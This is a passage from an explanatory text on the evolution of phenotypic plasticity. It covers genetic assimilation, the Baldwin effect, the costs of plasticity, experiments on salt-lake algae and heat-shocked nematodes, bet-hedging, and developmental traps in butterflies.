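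Ordinary selection can explain this result without any inherited effect of the heat. Suppose every fly has an inherited score, the vein fails to form when the score exceeds 10, and heat adds 4 points. In a population with an average score of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, about 31% of heated flies and fewer than 1% of unheated flies would lack the vein. Breeding from the heated flies that lack the vein raises the average score. Once the average reaches 9, about 93% of heated flies and 31% of unheated flies lack the vein.

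Heat still adds 4 points at the end of this example, so selection has raised the reaction norm's elevation without changing its slope. If the average climbed to 14, nearly all flies would lack the vein with or without heat, and a biologist who compared only those two treatments would conclude that plasticity had disappeared. Scheiner and colleagues raise this objection to Waddington's experiments, which measured traits that were either present or absent at only two temperatures. He would have needed intermediate and more extreme temperatures as well to detect a change in slope.

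The flies therefore demonstrate genetic assimilation if the term requires only that a trait appear without its cue. Waddington's theory also predicted that inherited factors would replace the plastic response, and his data cannot show whether this happened.

### The Baldwin effect

The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin had proposed a related idea in 1896, which biologists call the *Baldwin effect*. He proposed that animals that can learn, or otherwise adjust during their lives, survive conditions that would kill less flexible ones, and that heritable change can then build on their success. Scheiner and colleagues read Baldwin as describing how plasticity speeds adaptation under continual selection in one direction. He did not require the plasticity to disappear afterwards.

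Baldwin's claim seems to contradict the table above, where plasticity slows genetic change. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) helps explain when each result holds. The simulated organisms each had a small neural network with 20 connections. Each connection could be on or off, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations was useful. For each connection, a gene set it on, set it off, or left it open for the organism to set by learning. An organism tried up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections, and the sooner it found the useful combination, the more offspring it had.

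An organism whose genes set ten connections correctly and left the other ten open has 1,024 settings to search, and has about a 62% chance of finding the right one within 1,000 tries. Each additional connection its genes set correctly halves the number of settings to search, so selection can favour partial solutions. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection has no effect until an organism happens to be born with all 20.

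Offspring in the simulation inherited their parents' genes but not what their parents had learned. Over the generations, genes that set a connection wrongly disappeared and correct ones became common, but many connections stayed open to learning. An organism with only a few open connections learned them so quickly that setting them genetically brought little further benefit.

Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem in which fitness is flat except at a single point, and learning creates a slope around that point that selection can follow. In the jumping-optimum example, fitness already rises smoothly towards the optimum, and plasticity makes the slope gentler. So whether plasticity speeds up or slows down genetic change depends partly on the problem. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation also had no penalty for learning beyond the time it took.

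### What plasticity costs

Scheiner and colleagues distinguish the cost of plasticity from a *limitation*, which prevents an individual from producing the right trait. An example would be development that goes slightly wrong more often when it depends on a cue.

To test the effects of each, they simulated individuals with ten genes for the fixed part of a trait and ten for its slope, all of which could mutate. An individual's chance of surviving to adulthood fell along a bell-shaped curve as its trait departed from the optimum. Each mating produced four young, with at most 256 matings per generation. The optimum jumped by two to four times the width of the curve. They ran 1,000 populations for 500 generations under each combination of settings.

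When plasticity did not itself reduce fitness, populations that started with enough of it to cover a fifth of the shift were much more likely to survive than populations that started with none. Nearly all extinctions happened within 20 generations, so populations that had not adapted by then rarely survived.

The survival penalty for plasticity depended on the total strength of an individual's plasticity genes, whether or not a plastic response was needed. The same plastic response therefore carried a larger penalty when the genes had weak effects on the trait. To cover a fifth of the shift, an individual whose genes had strong effects needed a total strength of 0.2, which multiplied its chance of survival by 0.98. An individual whose genes had effects five times weaker needed a total of 1, which multiplied its chance of survival by 0.61, even though both individuals had the same trait and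 the same lag.

The cost of plasticity greatly reduced the share of populations that survived when genes were weak, but only modestly when they were strong. Costly plasticity made rescue less likely after small jumps, because the plastic response then brought too little benefit to outweigh its cost. A limitation on plasticity, which Scheiner and colleagues modelled as random error that grew with the plastic response, had little effect on survival.

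Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2019), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XVII. Response to climate change*, added random fluctuations to the same model. Populations now evolved plasticity before the jump, to a degree that matched the cue's reliability. A reliable cue usually helped them after the jump. But when plasticity itself lowered fitness, a reliable cue reduced survival in some cases, because populations had evolved more plasticity in the old environment and so lost more fitness to it. Weak plasticity that lowered fitness in this way was again worse than none.

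The fitness penalty for plasticity did even more harm when the environment kept changing. In one set of runs, the optimum moved by 0.06 units a generation, and over 90% of populations without plasticity survived for 1,000 generations. Fewer populations survived when plasticity carried a fitness penalty, unless its effect on the trait was very strong. In the populations with this penalty, plasticity declined at first and then rose steadily, and extinctions became more frequent as it rose.

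Selection favoured plasticity that was driving the populations extinct, probably because selection acts on relative rather than absolute fitness. After 500 generations the environment had moved 30 units, so a slope only 0.02 steeper than average shifted the trait by 0.6 units. This gave the individual an advantage over its neighbours with only a small extra fitness penalty. But its neighbours' descendants could gain in the same way, and the whole population ended up with a larger penalty. Scheiner and colleagues compare the outcome to *evolutionary suicide*, a term for adaptation that leads to extinction.

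These results matter only if plasticity has large fitness costs, and the evidence suggests its costs are usually small. Scheiner and colleagues cite a review that found little sign of them in multicellular organisms, and another study that found them mainly under severe stress. They also cite a survey of plants in which only about a third of traits showed adaptive plasticity, fewer than one would expect if costs were low. Selection may have already removed the high-cost kinds of plasticity, leaving only low-cost ones for researchers to measure, which would reconcile these findings. Costs could then appear when a changing climate pushes responses beyond their usual range.

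### How long assimilation takes

In the 2017 simulations, plasticity rose during the first 25 generations after the jump. If it had no fitness cost and no errors, it then stayed at the new level, as it did in the population that kept its 4 plastic units. Costs and errors made it decline, but usually over hundreds of generations. Plasticity fell substantially within 200 generations only when errors accounted for at least 40% of the trait's variance, a share that Scheiner and colleagues consider unrealistically high based on the measurements they know of.

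Fluctuations alone had an even weaker effect. In the 2019 model, plasticity that carried no fitness penalty often came close to its peak about 10 generations after the jump, then took up to 100,000 generations to return to the level that matched the cue's reliability. The rapid rise had used up most of the genetic variation in slope, so further change depended on new mutations. Assimilation was faster in Lande's model, perhaps because he assumed that this variation never ran out.

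Few environments stay constant for that long, and each new change would favour plasticity again. Scheiner and colleagues therefore expect full assimilation to be rare in nature. They know of no clear demonstration in a wild population, although tiger snakes on islands come close. Snakes from populations that have long lived with a new kind of prey are less plastic than others, but the researchers who studied them did not measure genetic variation, selection or changes in the environment, so other explanations remain possible. Since plasticity declines slowly, a species may still be very plastic as a result of one episode of strong selection long ago, even if plasticity brings it no particular advantage now.

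Hatakeyama (2026), in *Evolutionary Le Chatelier's Principle*, arrives at a similar account of the two timescales without assuming anything about particular genes. In the model's main example, fitness depends on a trait *x*, an inherited baseline *y* and an optimum α:

fitness = −(*s*/2) × (*x* − α)² − (*c*/2) × (*x* − *y*)²

Here *s* is the strength of selection towards the optimum and *c* is the fitness penalty for expressing a trait that differs from the baseline. The trait adjusts within a lifetime to the best compromise between the optimum and the baseline, but the baseline changes only over generations. When α jumps, the trait immediately covers a share *s*/(*s* + *c*) of the distance. Because the difference between trait and baseline reduces fitness, selection then moves the baseline towards the trait, which lets the trait move further. Both eventually reach the new optimum.

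If mutation adds a variance *V* to the baseline in each generation, the time the baseline needs to cover about 63% of its distance is

τ = √[(1/*V*) × (1/*s* + 1/*c*)]

With *s* = 1 and *V* = 0.001, the value in Hatakeyama's simulations, the formula gives these results.

| Cost of plasticity, *c* | Share of the shift covered at once | Generations for 63% of the genetic change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 33 |
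| 1 | 50% | 45 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 105 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 318 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

The better the plastic response, the longer the genes take to replace it, and they never do if plasticity carries no fitness penalty. Simulations with 10,000 individuals matched the formula, but they share its assumptions, so they test the mathematics and not whether organisms behave this way. The model also assumes that the plastic response moves the trait to its best available value, which excludes responses in the wrong direction. Hatakeyama proposes testing experimentally whether populations assimilate more slowly when genetically identical individuals differ more from one another. They should, because such variation would indicate a weak pull between trait and baseline.

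In this model, the baseline evolves but the strength of the plastic response does not. If the old conditions returned after full assimilation with *s* = *c*, the trait would immediately move halfway back. The trait therefore partly persists without its cue even though no plasticity has been lost, much as in the threshold account of Waddington's flies.

### Heat-shocked nematodes

Experiments on nematodes show how easily such a shift can look like the loss of plasticity. In *Rapid Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity and Shifting Thresholds of Genetic Assimilation*, Sikkink, Reynolds and colleagues (2014) crossed 26 wild strains of the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis remanei* to obtain a genetically varied population. They gave young larvae a four-hour heat shock at 36.8°C. About 30% of larvae raised at 20°C survived, compared with 63% of those raised at 30°C. The 30°C temperature was stressful but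 not lethal, and it acted as a cue that prepared the larvae for the more severe heat.

Sikkink and colleagues then kept two lines at 20°C and exposed their larvae to the heat shock ten times, every second generation or less often. They gradually raised the shock temperature, up to 37.2°C, to keep killing 70 to 80% of the larvae. Four control lines went through the same handling without the heat shock. By the end, nearly 85% of larvae from the selected lines survived a 36.8°C shock when raised at 20°C, and raising them at 30°C no longer improved their survival, whereas the control lines had kept this plasticity.

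The result looked like complete genetic assimilation in a few dozen generations, but Sikkink and colleagues did not find the gene activity expected from it. Under complete assimilation, genes that previously became active only at 30°C should be active all the time in the selected worms. Most of the 89 genes they identified for heat shock proteins, which protect cells from heat damage, still responded to temperature as strongly as before.

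They then tested the ancestral population and one line of each type over a wider range of shock temperatures, from 36.5 to 37.8°C. Above 37°C, worms from the selected line survived better if they had grown up at 30°C, and the benefit was larger than in the ancestors. Selection had raised the shock temperature at which growing up at 30°C made a difference, putting it above the range of the original test. Only one selected line was tested over the wider range, so it is uncertain whether the other changed in the same way.

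This also helps explain how the worms changed in ten rounds of selection when the models predict that change takes hundreds of generations or more. The models calculate how long selection takes to remove a plastic response, and the worms never lost theirs. The worms instead became more resistant overall, which strong selection on a genetically varied population can achieve quickly.

However, the experiment did not test Baldwin's idea. The selected lines grew up at 20°C throughout and experienced the shock without first being warmed to 30°C, so a plastic response to that warmth could not have kept them alive while their genes changed. A direct test would have to compare populations with and without a working plastic response under the same new stress.

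## A salt-lake alga: plasticity when the environment is hard to predict

In Lande's model of a sudden shift, plasticity eventually declines because the cue is sometimes wrong. Luis-Miguel Chevin and his colleagues have studied how such errors affect *Dunaliella salina*, a single-celled alga that lives in salt lakes and coastal lagoons. Its cells have no rigid wall, so they swell or shrink almost at once when the water's salinity changes. They then adjust more slowly by making or releasing glycerol, which balances the salt outside.

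The alga divides about once a day, and a robot can move hundreds of populations from one salinity to another. This let the researchers vary how well one salinity predicted the next while keeping the average salinity and the size of its fluctuations the same.

### How strongly to respond to an unreliable cue

The theory behind the experiments concerns a trait that an organism sets once, during development, and that selection acts on later. The best slope for its reaction norm is

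best *b* = *B* × ρ

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the cue and the conditions at the time of selection. If the cue is perfect, ρ is 1 and the trait should move as far as the optimum does. If the cue carries no information, ρ is 0 and the best response is none.

If the cue and the later conditions both have variance *V*, then

average lag² = *V* × (*B*² − 2*B*ρ*b* + *b*²)

which is smallest when *b* equals *B*ρ. A full-strength response (*b* = *B*) gives 2*B*²(1 − ρ)*V*, and no response gives *B*²*V*. The full-strength response is therefore worse than none whenever ρ is below 0.5.

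For example, suppose the optimum is 4 units above average in half of all generations and 4 units below in the rest, and that the cue is right six times out of ten, which makes ρ equal to 0.2. Under the growth rule from the jumping-optimum example (0.2 − 0.01 × lag²), two populations compare as follows:

- No response: the lag is always 4, the average lag² is 16, and the growth rate is +0.04.
- Full-strength response: the lag is 0 six times out of ten and 8 otherwise, the average lag² is 25.6, and the growth rate is −0.056.

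The responsive population dies out even though its cue is right more often than not. The best slope, a fifth of full strength, raises the growth rate only to 0.046, so a cue this weak is of little use even to an organism that responds to it optimally.

### Extinction from too much plasticity

In *Phenotypic plasticity and population viability*, Reed, Waples and colleagues (2010) simulated what this does to whole populations. Each population started with 1,000 juveniles and ran for up to 150 generations. In every generation, the program drew a new optimum and a new cue at random, with a correlation between the two of 0 to 1. The average slope could not evolve and was set between 0 and 0.99, where 1 would be full strength. Reed and colleagues ran 500 populations for each combination of slope, cue reliability and variability of the optimum.

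When the optimum varied little, populations survived without plasticity. At intermediate variability, about 20% of the populations without plasticity died out. Almost no plastic population died out if the cue's correlation with the optimum was above about 0.6, even when the plastic response was weak. When the correlation was below about 0.5, strongly plastic populations died out considerably more often than weakly plastic ones. In the formula, a full-strength response stops being better than none at a similar value of ρ.

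At the highest variability, nearly all populations with little or no plasticity died out, however reliable the cue was. Strongly plastic populations did much better with a reliable cue, but nearly all of them also died out when the correlation was below about 0.4. To survive in such an environment, a population needs both strong plasticity and a cue that stays reliable.

The model included no fitness penalty for plasticity itself, so the extra deaths came from traits that overshot the optimum when the cue was wrong. Reed and colleagues conclude that human activity could endanger a species by breaking the link between a cue and what it used to predict, even if average conditions stayed the same. Day length, for example, may stop predicting when insects are plentiful if the insects' timing depends on temperature.

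### Salinity that changes at random

In *Phenotypic memory drives population growth and extinction risk in a noisy environment*, Rescan, Grulois and colleagues (2020) grew 1,074 lines of *Dunaliella* from three strains, alone or in every possible pair. A robot moved 15% of each population into fresh medium with a new salinity twice a week for four months, or about 100 generations. The researchers excluded one strain from the analysis because it grew too slowly to make up for this dilution.

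Most lines experienced random salinities averaging 2.4 moles of salt per litre (M), about four times the salinity of seawater, with a standard deviation of 1 M. The treatments differed in *autocorrelation*, the correlation between the salinities before and after a transfer. At 0.9, the new salinity was usually close to the old one, and at 0 the two were unrelated. At −0.5, high salinities tended to follow low ones and vice versa. Each treatment included 39 different random sequences, so that the result would not depend on a single unusual sequence.

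*Predictability* is the square of the autocorrelation, the share of the variation in salinity that the previous salinity explains. The typical jump in the table is the root-mean-square change in salinity, calculated from the autocorrelation and the standard deviation.

| Autocorrelation | Predictability | Typical jump in salinity | Lines extinct by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.7 M | 72% |
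| 0 | 0 | 1.4 M | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 M | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.4 M | 34% |

Predictability alone cannot explain these results, because the treatments at −0.5 and 0.5 were equally predictable but had very different extinction rates. The size of the jumps explains more, but not why the lines at 0.9 did no better than those at 0.5. Long spells at high salinity may have offset the benefit of small jumps, since populations at a constant 3.2 M grew slightly too slowly to make up for the dilution.

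### How the last salinity affects the next

The jumps matter because a cell's ability to cope with its current salinity depends on the salinity it or its recent ancestors lived in. Populations grew fastest after moving from high to low salinity and shrank after moving from low to high. A cell that enters less salty water can get rid of glycerol quickly, and Rescan and colleagues detected a change within 16 minutes, but a cell that enters saltier water has to make new glycerol, and a difference appeared only after 135 minutes. When they moved cells from 0.5 M to 3.5 M, most died before the researchers could measure their glycerol.

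Rescan and colleagues call this effect of past conditions *environmental memory*. The populations went through two to five generations between transfers, so some of the memory must pass from mother cells to daughter cells. When an alga divides, its daughters inherit its contents, including glycerol. The effect is therefore a form of transgenerational plasticity, like the longer helmets of young water fleas whose mothers lived with midges. Genetic change probably doesn't explain the effect, because three generations are too few for much of it and populations grown from single cells showed the same pattern.

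They then fitted two growth curves to the data, one using only the current salinity and the other also using the previous one. In simulations with the actual salinity sequences, the curve with memory gave extinction patterns similar to the real ones. The curve without memory gave the opposite ranking, with the fewest extinctions at autocorrelations of −0.5 and 0. Without memory, the order of the salinities does not affect average growth, so positive autocorrelation only does harm, by grouping bad salinities together and giving a population no time to recover between them. In the real alga, the benefit of small jumps outweighed this harm.

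The glycerol level left over from the last salinity acts like a response to an old cue. It helps if the next salinity is similar and can be fatal if the next is much higher. Mixtures of two strains survived no better than single strains, so this experiment gave no sign that extra genetic variation rescued populations.

Like salt tolerance, the growth of microscopic algae can depend on past conditions. *Nutrient storage links past thermal exposure to current performance in phytoplankton* (Anderson, Fey and colleagues, 2025) connects the effect of past temperatures on growth to the nutrients that cells have stored. Colin Kremer, a member of the team, told UConn Today, in *Stocking Up on Snacks*, that they think the mechanism is probably common among such algae.

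### Less predictable conditions, weaker plasticity

The extinction experiment lasted only four months and mostly tested the plasticity the algae already had. In *Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments*, Leung, Rescan and colleagues (2020) continued the same kind of treatment for more than 500 generations to see whether plasticity would evolve. They used 32 populations in fluctuating salinity and four at a constant 2.4 M, and diluted them less severely to avoid extinctions.

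At the end, the researchers kept every population at 2.4 M for ten days so that all the cells started in a similar state. They then moved samples to 0.8 M and 4.0 M and measured the size, internal complexity and chlorophyll of individual cells for ten days. Cells in the saltier water were smaller and contained less chlorophyll. They measured plasticity as the distance between the average cells at the two salinities, with all three traits combined.

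After ten days in the new salinity, populations that had evolved under less predictable conditions were less plastic, as expected from the theory. Predictability explained 62% of the variation in plasticity among the 32 populations. The result held in both strains and in populations grown from single cells. Because the members of those populations were genetically identical, the differences between salinities came from plasticity rather than selection during the test.

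The populations from the −0.5 and 0.5 treatments evolved similar degrees of plasticity, so predictability seems to have affected the evolution of plasticity more than the size of the jumps did. Extinction in the earlier experiment depended more on the size of the jumps.

The four populations kept at constant salinity had not needed plasticity for 500 generations, but they were about as plastic as populations from highly predictable conditions. Leung and colleagues conclude that unpredictable conditions selected against plasticity more strongly than any loss of fitness from maintaining it did. The sample is small, but the result fits the models in which plasticity that reduces fitness only slightly takes hundreds of generations or more to disappear.

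The experiment supports the direction of the rule but not the exact equation *b* = *B*ρ, because Leung and colleagues did not measure how much the best cell shape changes with salinity. They also did not test whether the less plastic populations survived unpredictable salinity better. The pattern was absent on the first day after the move and during the days of fastest growth, when cells looked much alike at both salinities.

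### Results that fit less well

Rescan, Leurs and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evolution of environmental tolerance, acclimation, and physiological plasticity*, studied growth and glycerol instead of cell shape. They kept 25 populations for about 200 generations, six at constant salinities and 19 in the four fluctuating treatments. They then grew each population for a week at each of nine salinities between 0.1 M and 4.7 M. From each of these, they moved samples to every new salinity that the dilution allowed, which gave 75 combinations of past and current salinity, and measured growth over three days.

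In populations from the completely unpredictable treatment, each additional 1 M of past salinity raised the current salinity at which they did best by about 0.67 M. Up to 50% of cells that had lived at 1.5 M or below died when they were moved to very salty water, but a week at high salinity beforehand almost eliminated these deaths.

Past salinity had a statistically stronger influence on the best current salinity in populations from more predictable treatments, which seems to agree with the theory. However, populations from the 0.9 treatment resembled those from −0.5, and those from 0.5 resembled those from 0. Since the −0.5 and 0.5 treatments were designed to be equally predictable, something other than predictability must have contributed.

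Rescan and colleagues measured glycerol in eight of the populations. Contrary to the simple theory, those from less predictable treatments were more plastic. They made more glycerol than the others at high salinity and about as little at low salinity.

One explanation is that the rule *b* = *B*ρ applies to a trait that is fixed after development, but an alga can keep adjusting its glycerol. In a later model by Lande, for traits that change continuously during life, the best degree of plasticity does not depend on predictability unless being plastic itself reduces fitness. A model by Gabriel and colleagues even predicts that organisms with reversible plasticity should tolerate a wider range of conditions when their information is poor.

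In *Predicting population genetic change in an autocorrelated random environment*, Chevin and colleagues tracked two competing strains of the alga in over a hundred lines. Selection for one strain was stronger when salinity was more predictable, and including the previous salinity improved predictions of that strain's spread. The cells' plastic memory thus helps determine which genes spread. In *Phenotypic plasticity evolves at multiple biological levels in response to environmental predictability*, Leung, Grulois and colleagues (2023) extended the work on evolved plasticity from cell form to the underlying molecular mechanisms.

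The evidence from outside this group is mixed. Manenti, Loeschcke and colleagues (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity is not affected by experimental evolution*, found that evolution in constant, predictable or unpredictable temperatures did not affect plasticity. Few researchers have run such experiments, so it is uncertain how widely the alga's result applies.

### Rescue in a noisy environment

A population may face a sudden shift and an unreliable cue at the same time. Ashander, Chevin and Baskett (2016), in *Predicting evolutionary rescue via evolving plasticity in stochastic environments*, added random fluctuations and changes in population size to Lande's model, in which plasticity first rises quickly after a shift and then slowly declines. In their version, the average optimum jumps and the cue's reliability changes at the same moment. Three things then reduce the population's growth:

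- The average trait is far from the new average optimum.
- The optimum keeps fluctuating, and the trait does not follow it exactly.
- Differences in slope make individuals vary more than they did in the old conditions, so many have traits far from the optimum.

Steeper slopes quickly reduce the loss from the shift itself, as in Lande's model, but they also make the trait overreact to each fluctuation.

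In their main example, the cue's correlation with later conditions falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the best slope falls from 0.5*B* to 0.4*B*. The shift still favours steeper slopes. By their equations, the average slope rises to about 0.94*B*, then takes hundreds of generations to come down.

Ashander and colleagues report that the rise in plasticity often made the loss from fluctuations more than four times greater. If the cue is too unreliable after the shift, this loss keeps long-run growth below zero, and the population dies out even though its average trait has reached the new average optimum. Rescue is therefore possible only if the cue's reliability after the shift is above a critical level. A less reliable cue raised the risk of extinction whether the shift was large or small and whether the population started with much or little genetic variation in slope.

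Models without random fluctuations leave out this danger. In the jumping-optimum example, which is one of them, more plasticity in the right direction always helped. Plasticity gives a population time after a single large shift, but that time can help little if conditions around the new average are hard to predict.

### Bet-hedging and genetic tracking

An organism without a useful cue can still benefit from *bet-hedging*, a strategy that lowers the variation in a genotype's success from one generation to the next, even if it also lowers average success. In *diversified* bet-hedging, a genotype produces different kinds of offspring in the same conditions, so that some will suit whatever conditions come. This differs from plasticity because the offspring do not respond to a cue. In *conservative* bet-hedging, all offspring have a trait that does tolerably well in every condition.

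Suppose salty and dilute years are equally common and impossible to predict. A parent whose offspring all suit salty water leaves 2 survivors in a salty year and 0.1 in a dilute one. After one year of each kind, its lineage has shrunk to 0.2 times its original size (2 × 0.1) and is heading for extinction. A parent with half its offspring suited to each condition leaves 1.05 survivors every year, so its lineage grows by about 10% over two years. Both parents average 1.05 survivors per year, but growth multiplies from year to year, so one very bad year can undo several good ones.

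Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, simulated evolution under fluctuations of different speed and predictability. Each combination clearly favoured one kind of response:

| Speed of change | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Within a lifetime | Reversible plasticity | Bet-hedging |
| Over about a generation or a few | Plasticity fixed during development | Bet-hedging |
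| Over many generations | Genetic tracking | Genetic tracking |

In *genetic tracking*, heritable change follows the optimum, as in the model of gradual warming. It works when conditions change slowly enough for selection to keep up, and it needs no cue.

The simulated populations usually adapted to changes in speed or predictability if the same kind of response remained best. When the change favoured a different response, most of them collapsed quickly and many died out. A species that relied on plasticity, for example, could be in serious danger if a slight drop in its cue's reliability made bet-hedging the better response. Leung and colleagues found no such abrupt shift in the alga, whose plasticity declined steadily as predictability fell. Their experiment could hardly have revealed a collapse, though, because they chose the dilution to prevent extinctions.

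Intermediate strategies may also be common in nature. Joschinski and Bonte, in *Transgenerational plasticity and bet-hedging*, note that conditions are rarely completely predictable or completely unpredictable. *Evolutionary Rescue Through Partly Heritable Phenotypic Variability* simulates bet-hedging with a kind of memory, in which a genotype produces varied offspring that keep their parent's trait with a certain probability. In environments that alternated regularly, populations died out quickly when this probability was very low or very high, and lasted longest in between. With too little memory, offspring lose a trait that is still useful, and with too much, they keep it after conditions have changed.

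## Butterflies and guppies: plastic responses that go wrong

For many of the *Dunaliella* populations, the last salinity poorly predicted the next, which caused errors in both directions. A changing climate can also make a cue wrong in the same direction almost every year, as may have happened to the wall brown (*Lasiommata megera*), a European grassland butterfly.

Wall browns in north-western Europe usually have two generations of adults a year. The second generation's offspring spend the winter as caterpillars in *diapause*, a state of dormancy, and become adults in spring. Caterpillars respond to day length and temperature until about their third growth stage. Short days send them into diapause; otherwise they develop directly into adults the same autumn, adding a third generation.

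Day length on a given date is the same every year, but it is a good guide to the time left before winter only if caterpillars reach the sensitive stage at the usual date. Suppose the days become short enough to trigger diapause on 20 August. A caterpillar that reaches the stage on 25 August waits for spring. In a warm year, its mother may lay earlier and it may grow faster, so it reaches the stage on 15 August and develops into an adult without diapause. Its offspring have to hatch and feed in autumn, and those that cannot reach the overwintering stage in time will die.

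Van Dyck, Bonte and colleagues (2015) proposed in *The lost generation hypothesis* that warming has caught wall browns in a *developmental trap*, in which rapid environmental change triggers a harmful course of development. They treat it as a new kind of *evolutionary trap*, in which a response that used to serve an organism well now harms it because the environment has changed.

### The evidence from wall browns

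The wall brown's numbers in southern Britain have fallen by 87% since the 1970s, according to the background section of *The genome sequence of the wall brown, Lasiommata megera (Linnaeus, 1767)*. It has also declined sharply elsewhere in north-western Europe. Van Dyck and colleagues split broods of caterpillars between areas where the species had recently died out and areas where it survived. All the caterpillars in the areas where it had died out developed directly into a third generation, compared with 42.5% where it survived.

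If winter killed all the offspring of third-generation adults, the first group would leave no descendants in spring. The second group would still have 57.5% of its caterpillars in diapause, and these would have to do about 1.7 times as well as usual to make up for the loss. The mixture of early and late developers might work as diversified bet-hedging, although ordinary differences between families could also produce it.

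The comparison supports the idea that conditions in the lost areas push caterpillars towards an extra generation. It doesn't show that the extra generation caused the extinctions, because those areas may also differ in vegetation or land management. Van Dyck and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and expect heavy mortality only when autumn conditions are unfavourable.

*Larval development and diapause induction under climate change* (2025) describes a later experiment that tested the effect of warming directly. Researchers took young wall brown caterpillars from the Belgian coast, inland lowlands and inland uplands, placed them outdoors, and warmed some of their food plants by 0.5 to 3°C depending on the month. The warmed caterpillars developed faster and became smaller adults, but they were no more likely to produce a third generation. Region of origin made no difference either.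 Fewer caterpillars survived in the warmed group, which suggests that warming can harm the species without any error in timing.

Families differed substantially in their tendency to produce a third generation. If these differences are genetic, selection could favour the families that wait for spring.

Swedish experiments suggest that whether a butterfly enters diapause depends heavily on when its egg was laid. Ittonen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Winters restrict a climate change–driven butterfly range expansion despite rapid evolution*, put eggs from four populations in outdoor cages at three sites. In experiments started around 20 August, all 482 survivors entered diapause in 2021, and all but seven of 678 did in 2022. In a 2020 pilot started about two weeks earlier in the season, only 72 of 242 survivors (30%) did. The weather also differed between years, so the starting date may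 not explain the whole gap. But a two-week shift in egg-laying could plausibly turn a well-timed response into a badly timed one.

The idea that a third generation harms wall browns therefore remains a hypothesis. Wall browns have declined, and they can produce an extra generation when conditions are warm or eggs are laid early, but the link between warming, winter deaths and the loss of whole populations is much less certain. The one experiment that warmed the caterpillars did not find the expected increase in third-generation adults.

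### When an extra generation pays

An extra generation gives a population another chance to multiply, so it can also be an advantage. Suppose each caterpillar that develops directly leaves *m* caterpillars on average, and a share *p* of them reach the overwintering stage in time. If these survive winter as well as caterpillars that entered diapause a generation earlier, direct development pays when

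*m* × *p* > 1

With *m* = 5, at least a fifth of the offspring must be ready before winter for direct development to match waiting. If only 5% are ready, each caterpillar that develops directly has 0.25 overwintering descendants, compared with one for a caterpillar that waits. If a longer autumn raises the share to 50%, the number is 2.5. The same plastic response can therefore change from a trap into an advantage as warming continues.

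Kerr, Wepprich and colleagues (2020), in *Developmental trap or demographic bonanza?*, found this pattern in a model of another butterfly, *Pieris oleracea*. The model combined data on the butterfly's survival and reproduction at different temperatures and day lengths with 38 years of climate data. It predicted that a fourth generation had recently increased annual population growth in the southern part of the range. In the north-eastern United States, it predicted that longer warm seasons had at first killed the last generation and reduced growth. Kerr and colleagues think these populations may recover if the season becomes long enough.

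Field records suggest that extra generations are more often helpful than harmful. Wepprich, Henry and Haddad (2024), in *Voltinism shifts in response to climate warming generally benefit populations*, analysed 27 years of monitoring data on 30 butterfly species that have several generations a year. Larger late-season generations were associated with higher population growth over the following winter. Lost generations threatened only late-flying species at cooler sites in years with early frosts. The benefit was still too small to reverse the long-term decline of these butterflies.

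These are correlations, and favourable weather could increase both the late generation and winter survival. *Climate-induced phenology shifts linked to range expansions* (2019), a broader British study of 130 butterfly and moth species, found that early emergence in warm years similarly increased population growth in the 39 species with several generations a year. In species with a single generation, early emergence was associated with lower numbers the following year. These species respond to the warmth but have no extra generation to benefit from it.

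Some insects do seem to fare worse when they add a generation. *Identifying temperature cues driving increased voltinism in a geometrid moth* contrasts a moth whose extra generation appears to help its population grow with a pine bark beetle in the Italian Alps. In warm years the beetle's second generation is much larger, but catches fall afterwards, probably because the season ends before that generation can finish developing.

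Warm spells can also interrupt a winter dormancy that began on time. Caterpillars that wake between December and February use up fat reserves without finding food, as *Long-Term Phenological Shifts in Butterfly Species from Transylvania, Romania* explains. Survivors may become weak adults that lay fewer eggs.

### Why responses fail in extreme conditions

A warm August is within a wall brown caterpillar's normal tolerance, and the caterpillar still responds to it as its ancestors did. In more extreme conditions, where selection has rarely acted, the response itself can break down.

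Suppose two genotypes respond identically in ordinary years, but in extreme heat one leaves half as many survivors as the other. If such heat comes once in 1,000 generations, it reduces the weaker genotype's long-run growth by only about 0.07% per generation relative to the other. In a population of a few hundred breeding animals, chance would probably have more influence than selection on which genotype became common. Individuals could therefore differ greatly in their responses to extreme conditions, because selection has rarely acted on those responses. If the climate then changed so that extreme heat came in every generation, the weaker genotype's disadvantage would be 50% per generation.

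Experiments on the sperm of a salmonid fish fit this account. *Stressful environments induce novel phenotypic variation* reports measurements of sperm performance in increasingly acidic water. Differences in how individual males responded generally grew as acidity rose and were largest at pH 4, which is extremely stressful for salmonid reproduction. The researchers infer that some of these differences are genetic. Most unusual responses to such water are likely to be harmful, but a few may work, and selection could then favour them.

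Physical limits cause a more predictable failure. Suppose an optimum moves by 1 unit per degree of warming, and a plastic trait follows it exactly for the first 5 degrees, then cannot change any further. The lag is zero at 5 degrees and 5 units at 10 degrees. Under the growth rule from the jumping-optimum example, the population would start to shrink at about 9.5 degrees. Measurements taken during the first 5 degrees would not reveal the limit.

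Such a limit also makes an organism's tolerance lopsided. Chevin and colleagues point out that performance can fall much faster on one side of the best temperature than on the other, even if a trait value above the optimum is as harmful as one equally far below it. This happens because the plastic response runs out, or overshoots, on only one side.

### Guppies moved away from their predators

A plastic response can also go in the wrong direction from the start. In some streams in Trinidad, guppies (*Poecilia reticulata*) live with the pike cichlid, which eats them. Other streams have no cichlids, and guppies there face more competition and less food. For *Non-adaptive plasticity potentiates rapid adaptive evolution of gene expression in nature* (2015), Ghalambor, Hoke and colleagues moved guppies from a stream with cichlids to two streams without them, putting 38 pregnant females and 38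 mature males in each.

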